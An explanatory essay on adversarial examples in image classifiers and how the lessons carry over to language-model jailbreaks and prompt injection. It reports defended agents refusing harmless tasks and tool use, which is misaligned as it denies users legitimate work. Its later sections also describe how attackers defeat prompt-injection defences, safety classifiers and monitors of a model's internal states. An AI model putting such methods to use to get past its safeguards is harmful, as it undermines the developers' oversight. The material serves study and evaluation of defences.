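
Some features predict the label on ordinary images but are non-robust, meaning that an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image. Ordinary training encourages a network to use both robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

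Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each training image, they picked a category at random, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that category, and gave it that label. To a person, most of the new labels would look wrong, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the categories.

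In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become "cats". The visible features predicted the new labels perfectly in training but predicted the wrong ones in the test. A network that had learned only those features would have done worse than guessing, but the new network still got 43.7% right. They also built a dataset that kept mostly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, not just the training method.

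This theory explains transfer well, since different networks trained on similar photographs will find similar hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the easiest to fool with images altered to fool the original network.

The theory does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and were not useful for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. Interpretability researchers have since suggested another contributing cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

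These explanations are compatible. Near-linearity describes how small changes combine, while hidden features explain why networks that share no weights respond to the same changes. The hidden features also differ from the spurious correlations behind many medical imaging failures, because they still predict the right answer on new photographs from the same source. An ordinary test set therefore doesn't reveal the problem. Because the hidden features are useful, a network that learns to ignore them may lose some accuracy.

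### Stop signs and other physical objects

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually can't set pixel values directly, so researchers have altered objects instead, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misclassifies it as a speed limit sign. A camera photographs the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern computed for one photograph often fails in the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many randomly shifted, rotated and relit versions of the object and uses that average to adjust the pattern. This technique, called expectation over transformation, later helped researchers break defences that relied on randomness.

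Altered road signs became a standard illustration of the danger, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* questions whether many real attackers have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could also take the sign down. Attackers have clearer motives to get malware past a detector or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini asked of some of this research, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more work on attacks and defences for practical systems. The road-sign experiments are still useful because they show that a classifier's mistakes can survive changes of angle and lighting.

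### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training is the most successful defence that researchers have found for image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems, with θ for the weights and S for the permitted changes:

choose θ to minimise the mean of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the most harmful change to an image, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the loss low even after that change. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD to find a harmful version of each image, then adjusts the weights using the altered images and their original labels. It runs PGD again on the next batch because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

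If a program could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change fooled the network on those images. But PGD may miss the worst change, and a network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack. Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing worse changes by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no other attack relying on the gradient would do much better.

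The conjecture in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" has held up well. The paper reported that its CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks tested, which could change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a standard set of attacks, now lists the network's accuracy as 44.04%. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by only about two percentage points, while the accuracy of many other defences from the same period fell to zero.

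Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. A network trained against max-norm attacks may remain weak against Euclidean ones.

The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists an undefended network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, so it makes more than twice as many mistakes on them. This is the expected result if the defended network stopped using hidden features that were fragile but informative.

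This trade-off may be avoidable, though. Ilyas and colleagues described an artificial dataset on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training would not find it. The top network on RobustBench gets 93.68% of unaltered images right, only about one percentage point below the undefended network. But it is much larger, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Its accuracy therefore shows that more data and computing power can make up for most of the lost accuracy.

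### Defences that come with a proof

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified defences avoid this uncertainty by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the network's answer. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods of checking had not worked on networks larger than moderate size by 2019. They used randomised smoothing, a simpler approach that other researchers had recently proposed, and proved the strongest guarantee the method can give.

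Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, the program makes many copies of it, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, asks f to classify them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose that f gives the top category with probability at least pA and every other category with probability at most pB. Then no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the answer of g:

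R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, R comes to about 0.64.

The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker moves the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one. Most copies could have come from either cloud, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier f that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, and that even this classifier keeps its majority up to distance R. The proof does not depend on how f works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

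Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Correct on unaltered images | Certified Euclidean distance | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows guarantees over larger distances but hides more of the picture from the classifier. In his 2022 talk, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most.

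The guaranteed distances are small compared with the attacks that researchers usually test. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 8/255 produces a Euclidean change of about 12, which is about 24 times the 0.5 guarantee in the first row. If an attacker changes every number equally, that guarantee covers only about a third of one brightness step per number. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network that provably classifies 32.24% of images correctly under changes of up to about 8/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

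A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being mistaken.

### How the published defences broke

Most defences had no proof of robustness and did not use adversarial training. Their designers compressed the image, added randomness, cleaned the image with a second network or changed how the classifier processed its input. Many of these defences resisted PGD, which their designers took as evidence that harmful changes had become rare. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that the harmful changes remained and the defences had only made the gradient useless to the attack. Researchers call this gradient masking.

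Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All were supposed to work even when the attacker knew the network and its weights. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set.

Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding or compression. The attackers ran the complete defence to get its answer, but when computing the gradient they replaced that step with a smooth one that gave nearly the same output. An image looks much the same after compression, so they could often compute the gradient as if compression did nothing. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as attackers of physical objects do. When a defence ran so many calculations in sequence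 that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit, they searched over a different set of variables that avoided the long calculation.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recode each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resize the image and add a border | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
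| Compress or rebuild the image before classifying it | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Use an image generator to remove suspicious changes | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The recoding defence was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but it mostly weakened the attack instead. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against the weakened attack.

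The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training, and their designers had made more modest claims. One had a claimed accuracy of only about 16% under attack, which Athalye and colleagues could not reduce.

Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers used such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

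They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen does not show how often defences fail across the whole field. But they did not drop any defence for being hard to break, and reviewers had accepted all thirteen. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Others chose a poor goal for the attack, so that even a perfect search would not have produced a wrong answer. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. By design, this made the network's output jump after tiny changes to the image, so the gradient gave no useful direction. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced one such network to 0.16% accuracy.

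Researchers continued to make the same kind of mistake. In 2024 Carlini attacked a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The defended network classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves a classifier must be moving the pixels the wrong way, so he changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

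Carlini found this record surprising because image classifiers should be unusually easy to test. A tester can use gradient descent to search for a classifier's errors automatically, which nobody can do for bugs in ordinary software. But a designer has to show that no permitted attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A failed attack can mean that the defence is good or that the attack contains a mistake, and a designer who has spent months on a defence has little reason to look for the mistake.

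### Slow progress on a fixed test

Standard benchmarks removed some of this confusion. RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, including some that don't use the gradient. It also lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced it to 64.20%. A standard test can therefore catch careless claims but still overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence.

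In the main contest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 44.04% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87% for one from October 2020, a gain of almost 22 percentage points in a little over three years. Over the next five and a half years, the best accuracy rose by less than 8 points, reaching 73.71% by April 2026 with a network published in 2024.

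Carlini described the period after 2020 as a plateau. He said he had been optimistic because the earlier trend, if it had continued, would have put accuracy near 90% by 2024. By his count, researchers had written about nine thousand papers on the subject in ten years. He suggested that the problem may be too hard as stated, because the attacker knows everything about the network and can change any pixel. But most of the broken defences had failed at the task their own designers set, so their failure can't be blamed on an overly demanding standard.

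### Rules for testing a defence

The most lasting result of this work may be its rules for testing defences. A designer must first state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, because a claim without one can't be shown to be false. Athalye and colleagues gave the example of claiming 90% accuracy when no number in the input changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the network. That claim is specific enough to test, unlike "the network is robust". Testers must keep to the same limits. An attack that uses larger changes may reveal something important, but it doesn't refute the claim.

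*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* follows cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A designer may keep a small piece of information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't discover it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each image qualifies, but a fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with what they should have been. Athalye and colleagues added that a designer should not assume the attacker has little computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the network more robust.

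The central rule is to attack the complete defence with a method designed for it. The tester should work out why existing attacks fail and try to remove the obstacle, then vary the step size, the number of steps and the quantity that the attack tries to increase. Attacks that don't need the gradient provide a useful check, as do images altered to fool a similar undefended network. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that the gradient is misleading the tester:

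- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one.
- An attacker without access to the weights does better than one who has them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the changes still fails on some images.
- Random search finds harmful changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not increase the attack's success.

Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the attack works properly. For instance, an attacker who can change the image completely can always produce a wrong answer.

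Testers should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. A designer who reports the result of either attack alone can claim 50% accuracy, although an attacker who tries both will succeed on every image. Designers should also report accuracy on unaltered images and publish their code and trained networks. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did attacking them.

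Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. Researchers began to treat the five signs as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that some defences with masked gradients have none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tells readers not to follow its own checklist mechanically. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. To test a new defence, someone has to understand it well enough to design an attack against it.

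## How much of adversarial robustness carries over to language models?

A jailbreak is the closest language model equivalent of an adversarial example, since the model does well on ordinary inputs but fails on one that somebody searched for. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that researchers first treated jailbreaks like a vision problem and built automatic attacks modelled on PGD. These attacks were slow, needed a lot of compute and were less effective than skilled people. The lesson about defences carried over much better, since most of the language model defences they tested failed under adaptive attack, as image defences had before.

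### Why the norm ball does not fit

The norm ball ensured that a picture of a cat still showed a cat after an attack, so the right answer stayed the same. Jailbreaks need no such limit. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so the attacker may change the whole input. Write f(x) for the system's answer to input x, and let H be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other:

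image attack: find x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ y
jailbreak: find any x such that H(f(x)) = 1

The jailbreak problem has no original input, no distance from it and no correct label. Without a distance, researchers can't compare defences as they did for images, by saying that one holds up to perturbations of 8/255 and another only to 4/255. They also lack a rule for which attacks count. Rando and colleagues point out that a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text already had the text, but no agreed standard excludes such cases. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been pointless with an image classifier because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

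Without a limit on changes to the text, testers also lose a way to check their attacks. When an attack with no limit on its changes failed against an image defence, testers knew the attack was faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that attacks on text already have no such limit, yet automatic ones still often fail, even on undefended models. Testers therefore learn little about either the attack or the model when an attack on a language model fails.

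H is 1 when the model gives a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write down a formula for it, and gradient methods need a quantity that rises smoothly as the attack gets closer to success. Attackers therefore use a substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. If a search for that opening fails, some other wording may still get the harmful answer.

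Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images. One well-known automatic attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to find a string of 20 tokens, according to Nasr and colleagues. A ten-step PGD attack on an image needs about ten gradient computations. In 2023 Carlini and other researchers found that altered images broke aligned vision-language models more easily than altered text did.

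Finally, a company can change a chatbot at any time without announcing it, whereas a classifier that a researcher has downloaded stays the same. The chatbot may also be only one part of a system with several filters, so an outsider can't tell which part stopped an attack. Results are hard to compare even when a change is publicised. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that the model returned on 1 July with the problem addressed. Tests from before and after that date probably measured different safeguards, even though the model's name is the same.

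### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that these changes have made the whole field harder. Researchers struggle to define the problems, to solve them, and to evaluate the solutions. They sorted the difficulties into seven kinds and marked which ones affect each of six research areas:

| Research area | Defining success | Limiting the attacker | Separating the data | Searching for attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
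|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Models that resist retraining | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Poisoning and backdoors | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompt injection | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Membership inference | yes | | yes | | | | yes |
| Unlearning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular text or image was in the training data. This question has a clear answer for a small image dataset. It is harder to settle for a language model, which may have learned the plot of a novel from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having trained on the book. The training data may also contain many near-copies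 of the same passage.

Unlearning has changed even more. It used to mean making a network behave as if it had never seen a particular training example, which exact methods could do. Researchers now want to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of its knowledge of biology. The dangerous knowledge isn't contained in any single set of training examples, and it overlaps with useful knowledge.

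The table records four experts' judgement and does not rate how serious each difficulty is. At least one mark looks too harsh. Rando and colleagues list success as hard to define for prompt injection, but they also write that the goal is often clear, since a tester can check whether the model sent an email it should not have. Their case is strongest for jailbreaks, where neither the attacker's limits nor success is clearly defined any longer.

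Schwinn and colleagues reached much the same diagnosis independently. They describe robustness as a quantity that researchers can trap between two bounds:

damage done by the best known attack ≤ true worst-case damage ≤ damage that a proof allows

For small image classifiers, strong attacks raised the lower bound on the worst-case error rate and certified defences reduced the upper bound, although a wide gap remained. Attacks on language models are weaker and proofs are much harder to obtain, so the true worst-case error rate could be almost anything.

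Schwinn and colleagues also think that researchers confuse robustness with alignment. For example, some jailbreak benchmarks count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models will do it when a user simply asks. A poor score in that case reflects the developer's choice of rules, not how well the rules hold under attack. They want researchers to test one kind of harm at a time, use open models, and share leaderboards. They argue that not every paper has to address the whole problem.

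Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They accept two reasons for attacking language models, to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and they ask researchers to say which one applies. In their view, a vague definition of harm is acceptable when demonstrating a danger, but scientific work needs a narrow, formal problem.

The history of image classifiers gives some reason to doubt this remedy. The norm ball was the kind of simple, measurable objective that both groups recommend, yet after thousands of papers progress on it had become very slow. It did let researchers find out, often within months, that their defences had failed. A narrow benchmark for text would offer the same benefit, but it could also draw years of work towards a problem that matters to few users.

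### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

In his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that requires solving adversarial examples. For example, if a plan for safe AI works only when no input can ever fool a particular neural network, carrying it out would mean solving adversarial examples for that network, which thousands of papers had failed to do. He said there were many ways to avoid such problems but did not describe any.

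A test with secrets illustrates what he may have had in mind. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups by giving models secret information and running more than 20,000 attacks against them. The automatic attacker learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The code did not have to understand the conversation because it was checking for secrets it already knew, but a program can't recognise harm in the same way.

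After the talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini conceded that it might, because text has far fewer dimensions. He roughly estimated that an image has a million continuous numbers, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each drawn from about a hundred thousand possible tokens. That makes about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each can change by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction, it can take 17 values, which gives about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ versions of the image. There are far fewer possible prompts, but still far too many to search exhaustively.

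He worried that nobody would recognise a solution. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. This difficulty also weakens one of his reasons for studying attackers. He argued that if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. But attacks on text are still unreliable, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model won't deceive its user.

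### Can a language model tell whether an attack worked?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares people with language models used to judge whether answers are harmful. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

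On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than guessing on average. One of them correctly classified about 45% of the answers that a small Llama model gave to plain requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

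Such errors can make a weak attack look strong. Some attacks collect up to 10,000 answers to a request and count as successful if the judge flags any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

so the attack would appear to succeed almost every time, even against a model that never did anything harmful. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. A reported 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

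The "coin flip" in the title applies only to doubtful answers, though. To save labour, the researchers showed people only answers that an initial judge had already flagged, and people found 1,437 of them, about 22%, harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so judges would look better on a full set. The human review could also remove the initial judge's false alarms but couldn't add harmful answers it had missed. And the raters scored whether the model complied, so instructions that would never work in practice could still count as harmful.

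The models used to judge whether a jailbreak worked can miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 answers from an existing benchmark. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If 50 of 100 attacks had worked, the trained classifier would count about 58 successes and the most lenient chat model only 3 or 4. Surrounding a harmful answer with innocent-sounding text reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. The trained classifier's good result came from a benchmark's own validation answers, so it may be a poor guide to performance on the stranger output that attacks produce.

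High agreement with people can also be misleading. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, one judge agreed with people on 79.2% of a Qwen model's answers, but chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement because most of the answers fell into one category. The judge's Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.124. For two of the models, replacing one judge with another changed the measured success rate by about 30%.

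Published jailbreak success rates may therefore be unreliable unless someone has checked the models' answers by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of their attacks.

### What happened to the defences

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defences. Most of the designers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks came from gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests changes, and a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

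| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models screen the text | over 90% |
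| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. With images, by contrast, simple programs had beaten people.

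Developers collect known attacks, or generate attacks in advance, and train the model to refuse or ignore them. Nasr and colleagues compared the results with early adversarial training on images, which failed because the training attacks were fixed or weak. The version that worked for images needed new attacks for every batch, which seems impractical when one attack on a language model takes 256,000 trials.

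This kind of training can also make a model less useful. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) took models trained to resist prompt injection and tested them as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as files and email. None of the 97 tasks contained a real attack, but they inserted harmless phrases that sounded like attacks into some of the material the agents read.

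| Model and defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many of the defended models failed at their first step, before they had read any outside text. Some refused to use the tools, and others produced commands the software couldn't read. Li and Zhao think the models had learned to react to surface patterns such as suspicious words. In a separate test, the Llama model with StruQ refused 70.5% of harmless technical texts that mentioned things like bypassing a security check.

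The headline result, that defended agents ran out of time on 99% of tasks compared with 13% for undefended ones, combines figures from two different models. The 99% is for Mistral with SecAlign, but undefended Mistral already timed out on 49.5% of tasks. The 13% is for undefended Llama. Meta SecAlign's timeout rate was only one percentage point higher than that, though it ran on a slightly newer Llama. The increase in timeouts therefore varies greatly with the defence and the model. But Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. All of the models that Li and Zhao tested were small, with seven or eight billion weights.

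Developers can apply adversarial training to a language model's internal activations, which are continuous even though words are discrete. They use the gradient to push the activations in a harmful direction during training, and teach the model to behave well anyway. Something like the norm ball from vision research can then limit the size of these changes. However, a small internal change may not correspond to any sentence, and a carefully written sentence may cause a larger change than any used in training.

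Circuit Breakers, a related method, trains a model so that its internal states break down when it starts to produce something harmful, often making it write nonsense. Its designers had tested it by attacking the numbers that represent each token. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how Schwinn and Geisler changed three things about that attack and succeeded every time on both released models. This kind of attack requires the model's weights, but Nasr and colleagues also reached a 100% success rate using text alone. *Revisiting JBShield* describes similar failures among defences that watch a model's internal states for signs of an attack. Attackers found inputs that produced harmful answers while the internal states looked harmless, even when the defence monitored thousands of numbers. Carlini and Wagner had done much the same to detectors of adversarial images in 2017.

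Random smoothing of prompts adapts randomised smoothing from images to text. The program makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string of odd characters, but a persuasive story still makes sense with a few typing errors. The guarantee for images also depended on overlap between the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the altered one. The noisy copies of two differently worded requests for the same thing may barely overlap, in which case the proof provides no guarantee.

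Nasr and colleagues did not include smoothing among the twelve defences they attacked, so how well it withstands strong adaptive attacks is less clear than for the others. Running the model on ten copies of a prompt takes roughly ten times the computation, and the model has to work from damaged text.

A developer can leave the language model unchanged and add a separate classifier that screens its inputs and outputs. Such classifiers are also neural networks, and attackers can fool them along with the model they protect. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter could block them only by also blocking a lot of legitimate text. They still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

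Anthropic has reported better results with larger classifiers aimed at a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier system judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could get past it by making each look harmless on its own. Their replacement reads the answer together with the question. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, about half the rate. Two cases are too few to rule out luck, but a version that needs less computation had 5 in 569,000, almost the same rate as the new system.

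The final system first applies a probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computed while writing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that takes more computation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

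These are the developer's own tests, and experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the cheaper version, though this took much effort and automated tools. Earlier attacks had made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a newer attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

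The safeguards affect users little on average but a great deal in certain subjects. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI, in which an older model answered whenever Claude Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A biologist would notice these safeguards far more than the 0.05% figure for an earlier system suggests.

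### Four replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own position, including that the field looks harder only because researchers have finally started on real problems. This objection has considerable merit. Carlini's question about who the adversary is has an obvious answer for jailbreaks. Developers have also begun to grade harm without a formula. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Software engineers already rate security flaws on a similar scale. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The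 proposed ratings and the index still depend on somebody's judgement of what is harmful.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot never needs to explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but not for pictures of cats. The experiment with secrets supports this objection when a program can recognise the forbidden output. The objection is weaker for dangerous knowledge, because a user can often assemble it from answers to innocent questions.

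A third view is that several imperfect layers of defence may make failure rare enough. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers some support. In July 2026 its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one with their tools above $14,000. They attributed the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences.

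A $14,000 price would deter a casual attacker but not a government. FAR.AI calls the result a floor because it withheld some attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill. Rando and colleagues also object that layers of secret filters prevent outsiders from testing a system properly, and that this has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

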